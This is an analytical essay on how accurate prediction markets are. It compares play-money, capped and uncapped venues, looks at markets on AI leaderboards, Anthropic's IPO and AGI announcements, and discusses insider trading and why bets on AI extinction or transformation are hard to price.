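*What can we learn from scoring different election forecasts?*, by firstsigma, compares modern venues on the same questions about the US midterm elections of November 2022. It scores their forecasts from the day before the vote on a logarithmic scale. The third column below shows those scores converted into the average probability (a geometric mean) that each source gave to the actual outcomes.

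| Source | Type | Probability given to actual results | Chance of a Republican Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Scored forecasts, no betting | 66% | 46% |
| FiveThirtyEight | Poll-based model | 64% | about 58% |
| Manifold | Play money | 62% | 58% |
| Polymarket | Real money, no fixed cap | 60% | about 66% |
| PredictIt | Real money, $850 cap | 58% | about 71% |
| Salem tournament on Manifold | Separate play money | 54% | 74% |

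The Democrats kept the Senate. The ranking looks like a defeat for real-money markets, and Johnson (2024) reads it that way in *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem*, noting that traders could have copied FiveThirtyEight's public forecast. *Loss for Prediction Markets in the Election*, by arpitrage, scored the forecasts separately and also put Metaculus well ahead, with Manifold slightly better than FiveThirtyEight.

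But the races all depended on whether the polls were underestimating Republicans again. Real-money traders expected that they were, and lost. In 2024, traders who leaned the same way did better than the poll-based models. firstsigma estimates that it would take 10 to 50 similar results to show that one source is better than another.

Manifold's good result also owed a lot to one person, firstsigma, who was among the site's largest traders and held by far the largest position on a Democratic Senate. That trader had bet on the assumption that FiveThirtyEight was right. According to firstsigma, most of the points in Manifold's election markets were bet towards either FiveThirtyEight's forecasts or the real-money markets' prices. Manifold's price was therefore partly a mixture of other people's forecasts, and its accuracy doesn't show how well play-money traders would do with nothing to copy.

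The Senate column is more useful for judging caps. PredictIt, which was capped, and Polymarket, which was not, were about 5 points apart. Manifold and the Salem tournament, a contest with the same trading system but its own currency and users, were 16 points apart. Metaculus published a simple median of its users' forecasts, which gave the Republicans 60%, 14 points more than the version that weighted users by their record. Who took part and how much weight each person got changed the forecast by more than the gap between the capped and uncapped venues.

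PredictIt's fee could have sustained that gap even without the cap, as with the 2024 presidential prices. A trader who bought No on PredictIt and Yes on Polymarket would have lost about 2 cents on each pair of contracts if the Democrats won.

PredictIt's price had been out of line with the polls for some time. Three weeks before the vote, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 10/17/22* (2022) reported that PredictIt was 17 points above FiveThirtyEight's figure for the Senate, while Manifold was 5 points above it.

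### Few matched questions since then

Hypermind has the longest play-money record. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) analysed 1,141 Hypermind markets from 2014 to 2026, mostly on elections and geopolitics. The average gap between the market price and how often the event happened was 1.8 percentage points on Hypermind, 2.0 on Polymarket and 1.6 on Kalshi. Hypermind's Brier score was 0.119, compared with topic-adjusted scores of 0.155 for Polymarket and 0.151 for Kalshi. The real-money scores were based on 259 Polymarket and 183 Kalshi markets from the comparison site Brier.fyi.

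The calibration figures are good evidence that play-money prices can be read as probabilities on such topics. The Brier scores are much weaker evidence because the questions were different. Servan-Schreiber accepts this and calls the result parity. He adds that a conclusive test would need identically worded questions and prices from the same moment, and that such data are not available.

Servan-Schreiber also followed four political events in 2016 and 2017, including the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's election, on Hypermind, PredictIt and Betfair. Hypermind was 16% more accurate than PredictIt and 17% more accurate than Betfair, so PredictIt and Betfair were almost equally accurate even though only PredictIt had a cap. However, Servan-Schreiber chose the events because they were hard to predict, and when an outcome is a surprise, the least confident forecast scores best.

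Other projects aim to compare platforms on matched questions. *comparing forecasting platform accuracy*, a project on the funding site Manifund, had paired 43 questions across Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold but was still checking the data and had no results. *Is Polymarket more accurate than Manifold at p<0.05?* describes a student's plan to pair at least 150 questions for an undergraduate thesis. Manifold's traders put the chance of a statistically significant win for Polymarket at 44%.

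### Asking people instead of letting them trade

A forecaster who states a probability without betting needs no counterparty, pays no fee and locks up no money. If such forecasts match market prices, it is harder to argue that trading is essential, regardless of the betting cap.

*Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019), the best-controlled test, studied 535 volunteers in a forecasting tournament funded by US intelligence. The organizers had randomly assigned them to a market without real-money stakes, where they had to state how likely an event was before placing an order. The same people, seeing the same information, therefore produced both a price and a set of stated beliefs on 113 geopolitical questions. On the version of the Brier score used here, answering 50% every time scores 0.5.

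| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Simple average of all stated beliefs | 0.283 |
| Only the most recent 20% of beliefs | 0.249 |
| The same, with more weight for accurate forecasters | 0.217 |
| The same, pushed away from 50% | 0.210 |
| Market price | 0.227 |
| Average of the price and the last set of beliefs | 0.210 |

The market easily beat a simple average of the traders' stated beliefs, partly because trading already performs some of the steps in the table, such as favouring recent information. Once the researchers applied those steps to the stated beliefs, the beliefs did at least as well as the price, though the difference between 0.210 and 0.227 could be chance (p = 0.15). Combining the two was significantly better than using the price alone, so the traders had information that the price did not reflect.

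The last adjustment doubled the log odds of the averaged belief, which is the correction for a calibration slope of 2. Doubling the log odds improved the beliefs but not the prices. Prices in this market were therefore not badly compressed towards 50%, although they would be in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model of limited stakes.

Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the same tournament and sells forecasts, has compared its professional forecasters with Polymarket. Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* covers 25 interest-rate meetings at four central banks, with each forecast giving probabilities for a rise, a cut or no change. Over 1,756 daily forecasts, Good Judgment's average Brier score was 0.135 and Polymarket's was 0.159 (lower is better). When each meeting counted equally, the scores were 0.102 and 0.126.

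Those 1,756 forecasts concern only 25 decisions, and Karvetski, who works for Good Judgment, gives no margin of error. Good Judgment also chose the subject, on which it already had a strong record. But both sides answered the same questions and were scored on every day for which they had forecasts, so the test is fairer than most. Polymarket has no fixed cap on bets, so allowing large stakes evidently didn't guarantee the better forecast.

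Crane and Strumpf cite work by Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), who found that Kalshi's markets predicted US inflation and unemployment figures at least as accurately as the consensus in Bloomberg's survey of economists, which involves no betting. A panel selected and weighted for past accuracy is harder to beat than an ordinary survey. On well-documented subjects, the choice of method may hardly matter. According to Dana and colleagues, earlier work by Goel and others found that betting markets were only very slightly more accurate than polls across thousands of American football games, and that statistical models with two or three variables came close to the markets.

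### Small errors, locked points and favourite causes

Play money gives traders little reason to correct small errors, which may be why the shocks in the Manifold experiment lasted for months. A trader who enjoys the game will look for the largest mistakes and ignore a price of 3% that should be 1%. But nobody pays tax on points, so tax can't widen the no-trade band.

A play-money trader can lose more by waiting than a real-money trader. Points in a long-dated market earn nothing, while a skilled trader could be multiplying them elsewhere. For example, a trader might be able to increase a points balance by 20% a year on short-term questions. The formula used earlier for locked-up money implies that this trader won't bet against an event four years away unless its price is above 52%, even if certain that the event won't happen. Less successful traders have less to lose by waiting, so they may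 set the price.

Manifold has sometimes dealt with this by offering loans. Each day it lent traders back a small share of the points in their open positions, and they repaid the loan when they sold or the market settled. If the loan is interest-free and equals 1% of the stake still tied up each day, a trader has 63% of the stake back after 100 days and can bet it again. That trader would bet against the impossible event at any price above about 9%, instead of 52%. The loans make tying up points less of a disadvantage, roughly as interest on positions does for dollars. They also let people bet more than they own, so a trader may be unable to repay after a run of losses. No study appears to have measured whether Manifold's long-dated prices improved when loans were available.

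Supporters can also bid up a favourite cause, since losing points matters so little to them. Johnson describes betting as an expression of loyalty and cites research in which sports fans were reluctant to bet against their own team even when the bet was free. His main example, though, comes from a market with real money and a cap. In late November 2020, after Joe Biden had won, PredictIt traders paid up to 9 cents for a contract on Trump winning by at least 280 electoral votes. The risk of losing up to $850 evidently didn't discourage such bets, and the cap limited what anyone could earn by betting against them.

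### What play money implies for caps

These comparisons show that forecasts can be good without large stakes when relevant information is public and many people follow the subject, as with football, major elections and probably central-bank decisions. Where information is scarcer or harder to find, the evidence tends to favour real money, but it comes mainly from Rosenbloom and Notz's small set of events and from iPredict.

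Capped real-money markets could forecast worse than either uncapped real-money markets or play-money markets. A tight cap removes both the large profits that motivate research and the extra influence that play money gives to people with a good record. Successful play-money traders can stake far more than everyone else, whereas PredictIt limited all traders to $850 on a contract, whatever their record. The film study, the midterm comparison and Servan-Schreiber's four political events all compare play money with capped real money, but each is too small to settle the question.

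The evidence also comes mainly from short-term forecasts. The football and film forecasts were made at most a few weeks before the outcome, the midterm forecasts were made a day before, and Dana and colleagues' questions stayed open for an average of 102 days. None of these studies compared play-money and real-money prices on questions that took several years to settle, on very unlikely events, or on technical milestones for which traders had no bookmaker, poll or statistical model to consult.

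## Markets on AI companies, models and AGI dates

Little of the trading evidence so far comes from contracts on AI. Le's study of Kalshi left technology out, and tech contracts made up only 1.1% of the money in Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's Polymarket data.

AI markets are small compared with election markets. In Asterisk, Schwarz counted a few dozen markets tracking AI, with $25 million of trading on which laboratories would have the top models on certain dates. Polymarket's contracts on the 2024 presidential election attracted more than a hundred times that amount. Interest in AI markets comes in bursts. The Information reported in late 2025 that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million.

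Such totals can overstate how much money traders spent. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of November?* lists $7.5 million of trading on 15 contracts that settled in November 2025. Google won, but its contract had only $833,000 of trading, compared with $2.7 million for the contract on Mistral, a French company. If the $2.7 million counts each Mistral share at its $1 payout, and the shares traded at 1 cent, the Yes buyers spent only $27,000.

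### The contracts on offer

Many AI contracts are bets on who will lead a public leaderboard. Polymarket has one for the end of each month, and *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) gives October prices of 70% for Google, 23% for Anthropic, 3.5% for Meta and less than 1% for OpenAI. Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December 2026?* shows the year-end version in late July. Kalshi has a contract on coding ability, described in 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026).

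Other markets concern company events. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* offered seven ranges for the company's value at its stock-market debut (IPO), plus an outcome for no IPO. EconoTimes' *Kalshi Puts Anthropic IPO Announcement Odds Near Zero Before Nov. 1* (2026) covers contracts on when the company would announce its IPO. Polymarket opened *Jensen Huang rejoins NVIDIA by...?* within days of Huang's resignation as head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

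Most contracts on artificial general intelligence (AGI) are bets on whether a company will announce it. Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet that gives access to Kalshi's contracts, lists two of them in *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* and *When will any company achieve AGI?*. Polymarket's equivalent appears in ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*.

Contracts on companies can also indicate how traders expect regulation to affect those companies. When the US government called Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* used such contracts to judge the damage. Polymarket's price for Anthropic being valued at $500 billion or more that year fell from 90% to 76%, then recovered to 83%.

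Webster (2026) announced on 31 August, in *AI Disruption Has Plenty of Opinions. Now It Has a Prediction Market*, that the news site PYMNTS and the exchange Crypto.com were starting a regulated market on how AI affects people and businesses.

| Contract | Venue | Price in 2026 | Traded | Latest settlement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google has the best model at the end of October | Polymarket | 70% (13 October) | — | 31 October 2026 | 吳 |
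| Google has the best model at the end of December | Polymarket | 12 cents (late July) | $1,400 | 31 December 2026 | Orrery |
| Anthropic leads in coding at the end of December | Kalshi | about 60 cents (27 August) | — | 31 December 2026 | 商傳媒 |
| Anthropic announces an IPO in 2026 | Kalshi | 75% (19 October) | — | End of 2026 | EconoTimes |
| Anthropic is worth $1.50–1.75 trillion at its IPO | Polymarket | 66% (4 November) | $67,976 | 31 December 2027 | Polymarket |
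| OpenAI announces AGI before 2027 | Polymarket | 12% (June) | $78,000 | 31 December 2026 | ClearMarket |
| OpenAI announces AGI before 2030 | Kalshi | 44% (April) | — | 31 December 2029 | Solflare |

Betting caps hardly affect markets of this size. Kalshi's review level of 25,000 contracts equals an $11,000 stake at 44 cents each, and Polymarket has no fixed cap. The taker fee on a 44-cent contract is about 1.7 cents at Kalshi and 1 cent at Polymarket.

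Thin trading is the bigger problem. Polymarket Explorer's *Will Mistral have a #1 AI model by December 31, 2026?* had 86 traders, $1,008 of trading and $2 in fees by May. Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?*, a group of five contracts on how capable models will become, had $95,000 of trading in total but only $38 in the previous day. In Polymarket's year-end market, OpenAI's contract was priced at 9 cents after $194 of trading. The same market listed placeholders called "Company B" and "Company D" at 50 cents each, although nobody had traded them.

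A reader of Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional objected that one excellent forecaster's trade can add a lot of information to a thin market, but agreed that such a forecaster has little incentive to make the effort.

### A 7% chance at which nobody could trade

On 4 November 2026, two weeks before Anthropic went public, Polymarket's prices for its IPO showed how thin trading affects a quoted probability.

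| Value at the IPO | Displayed chance | Buyer of Yes pays | Seller of Yes gets | Spread | Traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1.25 trillion | 2% | 2.4¢ | 0.6¢ | 1.8¢ | $12,323 |
| $1.25–1.50 trillion | 6% | 7.8¢ | 5.1¢ | 2.7¢ | $19,467 |
| $1.50–1.75 trillion | 66% | 68.3¢ | 62.7¢ | 5.6¢ | $67,976 |
| $1.75–2.00 trillion | 18% | 21.0¢ | 15.0¢ | 6.0¢ | $127,216 |
| $2.00–2.25 trillion | 7% | 11.1¢ | 3.2¢ | 7.9¢ | $52,326 |
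| $2.25–2.50 trillion | Under 1% | 0.6¢ | 0.3¢ | 0.3¢ | $17,232 |
| $2.50 trillion or more | Under 1% | 0.3¢ | 0.2¢ | 0.1¢ | $12,378 |
| No IPO by the end of 2027 | 2% | 2.5¢ | 0.7¢ | 1.8¢ | $10,447 |

The 7% for $2.00–2.25 trillion is the midpoint between the 3.2 cents a trader could get for Yes and the 11.1 cents it cost to buy. A No contract cost 96.8 cents, so buying one was equivalent to selling Yes for 3.2 cents. Polymarket's fee would have added about 0.4 cents to the cost of Yes and 0.1 cents to the cost of No. Neither a trader who put the chance at 4% nor one who put it at 11% would have expected to profit at these prices. The spread accounted for almost all of the range of estimates at which trading wasn't worthwhile.

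The three outcomes with the most trading had the widest spreads in cents, so past volume was a poor guide to trading costs. No one could make a sure profit by buying a contract on every outcome, because a full set of Yes contracts cost $1.14 and would pay $1, and a full set of No contracts cost $7.12 and would pay $7.

Polymarket's website gave different figures for the favourite: 66% beside the outcome, 68% in its answers to common questions and 62.8% in a news summary. The 68% was the price a buyer had to pay. The 62.8% was close to what a seller would have received, though the summary may simply have been older.

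Anthropic's shares closed at $97 on their first day of trading, 19 November. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives a value in the $1.25–1.50 trillion range, to which Polymarket had assigned a probability of about 6%. But the valuation depends on the share count. A value of $1.3 trillion at $97 implies about 13.4 billion shares. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reported that an earlier price range of $70 to $78 valued the company at up to $1.4 trillion, which implies about 18 billion shares. The larger count probably includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. At 18 billion shares, the same closing price values Anthropic at about $1.74 trillion, in the range that traders had favoured.

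Traders seem to have noticed the difference late. On 4 November, the displayed chances of all outcomes above $1.5 trillion added up to about 91%. Duprey (2026), in *Anthropic's $1.5 Trillion IPO Odds Just Collapsed to 28%*, reports the fall to 28% on the morning of the debut and attributes it to a detail of the share count. Anthropic had just sold its shares above the planned price range, which should have raised the odds. The fall is therefore better evidence of how traders read the contract than of what they thought of the company.

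A play-money contract had the same ambiguity. The day before the listing, Manifold's *Anthropic IPO Market Cap (MNX)*, which follows a real-money futures price, stood at $1,739 billion. That was almost exactly right if market cap is calculated with the larger share count, but a third too high with the smaller one.

### What the ranking contracts measure

Most ranking contracts settle on Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots and vote for the better one. Schwarz argues that these contracts are nearly useless for decisions because AI experts don't consider such votes a credible measure of quality. Schwarz also criticizes Kalshi's weekly contracts for covering too short a period to help anyone choose a supplier or a policy.

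A price can accurately reflect a company's chance of leading Arena and still mislead people about which laboratory is ahead. In mid-October, traders gave OpenAI less than a 1% chance of leading Arena at the end of the month. Yet in late August, its models had held four of the top six places for coding on LiveBench, which scores models on set tasks.

Contracts on the same leaderboard can also settle differently. Suppose a Google model and a Mistral model share first place on 31 December:

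- Polymarket's contract on Mistral reaching first place during the year pays, because a tie is enough.
- Polymarket's year-end contract pays for only one company. If the exact scores are equal too, it goes by alphabetical order, according to Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*.
- Kalshi's contract on the top model goes by the higher score, then the number of votes, then the earlier release date, under the terms published by Kalshi.

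DeFi Rate also warns that Polymarket's monthly contracts name a company, whereas Kalshi's name a single model. Someone who bought Claude Opus 5.5 on Kalshi would lose if a different Claude model came first. Adding up the prices of all the Claude contracts doesn't give Anthropic's chance of winning, because Kalshi may not list every model that could win.

Under Kalshi's *TOPAI*, the exchange checks the leaderboard every morning, and a company needs to rank first only once before the deadline. Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?* gives OpenAI 51%, Meta 28% and xAI 23% for 2026. These prices can properly add up to more than 100% because several companies can each lead for a day. They provide little information about who will be ahead at the end of the year.

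Kalshi's coding contract settles on LiveBench scores, which avoids the objection to popularity votes. In August, Anthropic led OpenAI by 85.99 points to 83.94, and its contract cost about 60 cents. An eight-member panel put Anthropic's chance at only 35.0% and OpenAI's at 36.7%. Fees and the wait for a payout can't explain a gap this large. Someone who trusted the panel could have bought No for about 40 cents, paid a 1.7-cent fee and expected to make 23 cents in four months. Either traders doubted the panel, or too few had seen its forecast and were willing to act on it.

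The contracts on the nine listed companies all pay nothing if an unlisted company wins, which the panel thought 9.5% likely. One unlisted company, Abacus.AI, was in fifth place. If the panel was right, the nine Yes prices should add up to about 90 cents, and scaling them to total 100% would overstate every listed company's chance.

### Announcing AGI and building it

None of the real-money AGI contracts listed above requires a system to pass a test. Kalshi's contract on OpenAI pays if the company announces that it has attained AGI. According to Orrery, Polymarket's contract requires OpenAI or an official representative to announce that it has created AGI, and a consensus of credible reporting can also count as evidence.

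Kalshi's broader contract accepts an announcement from any company, public or private, but the company must explicitly say it has achieved AGI, not "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" performance. In June 2026 this contract stood at 71% for an announcement before 2030. The contract on OpenAI alone had stood at 44% in April for the same deadline. News between April and June may explain some of the 27-point gap, but a large gap is unsurprising because any start-up seeking publicity can settle the broader contract.

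Companies may also have reasons to claim they have reached AGI, or to avoid claiming it, that have little to do with technology. The Manifold question *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* includes, as one possible event, an OpenAI announcement of AGI in the form that matters legally for its agreement with Microsoft. The question defines AGI much more strictly, as a system that scores above 95% on an average of ten cognitive abilities. GPT-4 scored 27% on this measure and GPT-5 scored 58%.

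Forecasts put AGI itself later than the announcement prices suggest. In late 2025, according to The Information, Manifold's traders thought AGI was as likely to arrive before 2036 as after. Metaculus's long-running question on general AI sets practical tests, including assembling a model car and holding a long conversation in which judges try to tell the system from a person. Reading Kalshi's 71% as the chance of AGI before 2030 would make these forecasters seem to disagree far more than they do.

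Where the wording is similar, trading costs can account for the remaining price differences. In April, a Yes contract on an OpenAI announcement before 2027 cost 15 cents on Kalshi and 19 on Polymarket. Buying Yes on Kalshi and No on Polymarket would have cost 96 cents, plus about 1.5 cents in fees. The pair would pay $1 at the end of the year, a return of about 2.6% over eight months, which is no better than a savings account paying 4% a year. The trader would also risk losing both bets if the two exchanges interpreted an announcement differently.

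Spreads can also make opinion appear to change when it hasn't. Early in 2026, Octagon AI reported a 48% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI before 2030, which was the price of buying Yes. No cost 57 cents, so a seller of Yes would have received only 43. By April the price on Solflare was 44%, which was within the earlier spread, so the four-point difference need not mean that opinion had changed.

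Prices for later deadlines also look low compared with those for earlier ones. In June, the broad contract stood at 64% for an announcement before 2029 and 73% for one before 2031. These prices imply only a 25% chance of an announcement in 2029 or 2030 if none has been made by then. At the pace implied for the period before 2029, the chance over two years would be about 56%. Traders may believe that any company willing to make the claim will make it soon. Contracts with later deadlines may also be underpriced because they tie up money for longer.

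### A short and patchy record

No published study appears to report a calibration slope or Brier score for real-money AI contracts alone. The closest evidence is that buyers of cheap tech contracts on Polymarket lost about 20%, but those contracts cover much besides AI.

In any case, a simple Brier score would overstate these markets' accuracy. Suppose a monthly ranking market has 15 companies, and traders price the eventual winner at 30% and the other 14 at 5% each. The average Brier score is 0.035, which looks excellent beside the 0.25 for answering 50% every time, even though traders gave the winner only a 30% chance. The 15 contracts also amount to a single test, because they all depend on which company comes first.

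In the best-documented miss, futures traders underestimated Anthropic's value by more than half. After the "supply chain risk" announcement, they expected the company to be worth about $550 billion at its IPO. It raised private money at a $965 billion valuation in May, and in November it was worth $1.3 trillion even by the smaller share count.

By November they may have been too optimistic. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, notes that the value was far below the $2 trillion originally anticipated, and attributes the cooler market sentiment partly to the scandal around Nvidia's chief executive. If the value is calculated from the smaller share count, the traders who favoured $1.50–1.75 trillion were wrong too. One large underestimate and one possible overestimate, for the same company in the same year, don't establish a general bias.

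Prices for which laboratory will lead have swung widely. Gerlacher and Cohen write that opinion favoured ChatGPT when Kalshi's contract on the best model opened in November 2024. By December 2025, traders expected Google to win in 2026. Google's year-end contract on Polymarket was at only 12 cents in late July 2026, when hardly anyone had traded it, but in October traders gave Google a 70% chance of leading at the end of that month. These two contracts had different deadlines, and large swings are reasonable when a single release can change the ranking. Still, a price from five months before the deadline was evidently a weak guide to who would be the favourite near the end.

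Markets on model release dates have had some successes. The price of a contract on OpenAI releasing GPT-5.5 by 23 April 2026 rose from 64% to 87% before the release, according to Value the Markets' *OpenAI Executive Changes Impact Market Outlook for GPT-5.5 Release*. OpenAI released the model on 23 April (Miller, 2026, *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5*). Traders may have inferred the date from public hints, or some may have already known it.

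### Betting on a release date one already knows

OpenAI fired an employee for insider trading on prediction markets, according to a Wired article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. The company did not name the employee or specify the trades. A spokesperson said OpenAI's policies bar staff from using confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets.

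Unusual Whales, a financial data company, has flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket accounts as suspected insider trades on OpenAI since March 2023. Many were bets on the release dates of products such as Sora and GPT-5. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* describes one cluster, in which 13 accounts opened in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in 2025 bet $309,486 on the launch date. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* reports that four accounts made over $13,000 betting on the release date of GPT-5.2.

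These are suspicions based on signs such as an account's age, trading history and bet sizes, and a lucky newcomer could show the same signs. But 13 new accounts betting an average of about $24,000 each on the right date would be a remarkable coincidence.

A cap of $850 per account would have limited those 13 accounts to a combined $11,050. Such a cap would work poorly on Polymarket's main exchange, though, because accounts there are pseudonymous and one person could open more. Kalshi can enforce a limit more easily because it knows who its customers are.

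Prediction markets have become less welcoming to insiders. Gizmodo writes that they at first signalled that they would welcome insiders' informed bets. Kalshi bars insiders from all its contracts, and its ranking contract also excludes staff of the organization that runs the leaderboard, because they might see the votes first. By June 2026, exchanges were racing to curb insider trading (ABC News, 2026, *'Survival is at stake'*), and lawyers were advising traders on precautions of their own (Payne, Morris and Raja, 2026, *Insider Trading Meets Prediction Markets*). In October, Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argued that transparent trading helps to expose insiders (Stephanie, 2026, *Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading*). Polymarket's public record of trades helped Unusual Whales find the suspicious accounts, but the accounts are pseudonymous, so the record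 doesn't show whether their owners work at OpenAI.

### Better prices, fewer traders

Insiders can make a price more accurate, which is the main argument for letting them trade. *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes bets that revealed true information about military plans. A bet on a release date can similarly reveal an AI company's plans.

In a simple version of the Glosten and Milgrom model, market makers charge a spread to cover their losses to insiders. Suppose a release by the end of the month has a 50% chance, and 10 of every 100 traders know the answer. The other 90 buy Yes or No at random. If the release is coming, all 10 insiders and half of the others buy Yes, which makes 55 of 100. If it isn't, only 45 do. The chance of a release is therefore 55% when a trader buys Yes from the maker and 45% when a trader sells Yes to the maker.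 To break even, the maker has to sell Yes at 55 cents and buy it at 45 cents, a spread of 10 cents.

Each trade also carries information. After five purchases of Yes in a row, the makers' estimate rises to 73%. In this model, a larger share of insiders makes the price adjust faster and the spread wider in the same proportion:

| Insiders among 100 traders | Break-even spread | Estimate after five purchases in a row |
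|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 cents | 55% |
| 10 | 10 cents | 73% |
| 30 | 30 cents | 96% |

Insiders raise costs for ordinary traders. When 10 of 100 traders are insiders, the others pay 55 cents for a contract that is worth 50 cents on the information they have. If half of these ordinary traders give up, the insiders' share rises from 10% to 18%, and the spread must widen to 18 cents. That may drive away more of them, until insiders have nobody left to trade with and the price stops moving.

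Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on when insiders bet. The suspected trades on OpenAI's browser came in the last 40 hours, so they could have improved the forecast for two days at most. Market makers who fear such trades have to widen their spreads from the day a contract opens, which may be months earlier. An employee who knew in January that a model would miss its March deadline could keep the price more accurate for much longer, but would also have more time to take money from other traders.

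## Bets that may never pay: AI catastrophe and economic transformation

Nobody could collect on a contract about human extinction, and in an economy transformed by AI, a dollar won might be worth far less than a dollar today. Unlimited stakes and heavy trading would not make the prices of such contracts match the events' probabilities.

### A contract nobody can collect on

Suppose a contract pays $1 if AI causes human extinction before 2031, and a trader who puts the chance at 40% can buy a Yes share for 5 cents. If extinction happens, the trader won't be alive to spend the dollar, and if it doesn't, the trader loses 5 cents. So a Yes share is worth nothing to anyone who bets for their own benefit. A No share pays $1 in every future in which the trader is alive, so even this trader would do better to buy No.

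The price could still be above zero, because some people would buy Yes to make a point and others would not bet against them because of the wait for a payout. In the earlier example of an impossible event, a four-year wait could keep Yes as high as 14.5 cents. The same could happen here even if traders consider extinction likely. Lifting a betting cap would only help profit-seeking traders push the price towards zero.

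Play money doesn't solve the problem, because points are also useless after extinction. Scored forecasts have the same flaw. A forecaster who gives extinction a probability of p gets a Brier score of p² if humanity survives, and nobody calculates the score if it doesn't. Lower Brier scores are better, so someone who cares only about the score should answer 0%.

Manifold's traders nevertheless set prices well above zero. In September 2024, the question page *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* showed two related markets. The price was 7% in a market on whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030. It was 12% in the other, which Manifold was due to cancel in 2027, returning everyone's points. The higher price could be due to the cancellation, which removes the easy profit from betting on survival, or to thin trading. In both markets, the people holding Yes must have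 had some reason other than winning points.

### Paying the pessimist first

The best-known way to bet on a catastrophe is to pay the pessimist in advance. In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could end humanity. Under the terms in Caplan (2017), Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. The world doesn't count as ended while biological humans live on the Earth's surface.

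Both sides can benefit from this bet, but it is weak evidence of what either believes. Caplan described it as mainly a bet that real (after-inflation) interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since $100 at that rate doubles in 13 years. If the world ends, Caplan's savings will be as worthless as Yudkowsky's debt to him, so the chance of that doesn't affect which is the better investment. Likewise, a bank loan would also go unpaid if the world ended, so a pessimist who can borrow at less than 5.5% above inflation should prefer the bank.

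The probability matters more to someone who can't borrow cheaply. A pessimist who would spend the $100 at once, and values a dollar of spending in 2030 as much as one today, gains only if the chance of doom is above 50%. But Yudkowsky commented that the bet didn't necessarily reflect a strong belief. He wanted Caplan's perfect betting record on the side of human survival.

Later bets were more expensive for the pessimist. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) reports paying $250 to Greg Colbourn, who will owe $500 plus inflation in 2030. That is an interest rate of more than 19% a year, so Colbourn could probably have borrowed more cheaply. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes an earlier, larger bet in which the optimist gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. Colbourn will owe €20,000 plus inflation if still alive at the end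 of 2027. Publicity and early money for a cause may have been worth more to Colbourn than a cheap loan, and we can't infer a probability of catastrophe from either motive.

These bets also depend on trust. Readers of Caplan's original post asked whether Yudkowsky would be able to pay, or would remember to. Collateral would address that concern, but Yudkowsky would have to set aside more than the $100 he had received, which would defeat the purpose of being paid in advance. Kalshi couldn't host such a bet because it requires both sides to put up their maximum loss in advance. Prepaid bets will therefore probably remain private agreements between people who know each other, without the many competing traders whose bids and offers might produce a market price.

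### Smaller disasters and chains of short markets

A market could instead cover a disaster that leaves most people alive, such as an AI-caused accident that kills a million. Winners could collect, but readers would still have to work out the risk of extinction from the price. Suppose a contract that pays $1 costs 10 cents, and this accurately reflects a 10% chance of the disaster. If 2% of such disasters led to extinction, and extinction never happened without one first, the risk of extinction would be 0.2%. If 30% did, and there was also a 5% chance of extinction without such a disaster first, the risk would be 8%. The price doesn't show which assumptions are right.

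The smaller disaster is more informative when it is closely linked to extinction, but that link also pushes the contract's price further below the disaster's probability. Suppose the disaster has a 10% chance, and in half of the cases where it happens, humanity dies out before the contract pays. Yes buyers then collect in 5% of cases and No buyers in 90%, so the break-even price is 5/95, or 5.3 cents, rather than 10.

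Pessimists could also bet that governments will halt AI development. They expect to live longer if that happens, so money would be more useful to them in that case. They may therefore pay more for Yes than the chance of a halt justifies, which would push the market's forecast too high.

Another proposal replaces one distant contract with a chain of one-year contracts. When each contract settles, it pays the current price of the next one, and only the last depends on the event. Traders get their money back every year. But suppose every contract in the chain costs 10 cents when the true chance is 30%. Someone who buys this year's contract for 10 cents will collect 10 cents, unless other traders correct the price of next year's contract. To be sure of a reward for being right, the trader has to keep buying until the last contract settles, so the long wait returns.

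A chain of contracts doesn't help with bets on extinction. The last Yes contract is worthless to a self-interested trader, so the one before it, which pays the last contract's price, should be worthless too, and so on back to the present. A chain might do more for bets on AGI, but traders in an ordinary long-dated contract can already sell after a year.

### The value of a dollar after AGI

People would probably survive to collect on most contracts about AGI, but they might be much richer or poorer by then. Let q be the chance of AGI, m₁ the value of an extra dollar to a trader if AGI arrives, and m₀ its value if it doesn't. Someone who buys Yes at price p gains 1 − p dollars with AGI and loses p dollars without it. The two sides balance when

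q × m₁ × (1 − p) = (1 − q) × m₀ × p,

which gives

price = q·m₁ / (q·m₁ + (1 − q)·m₀).

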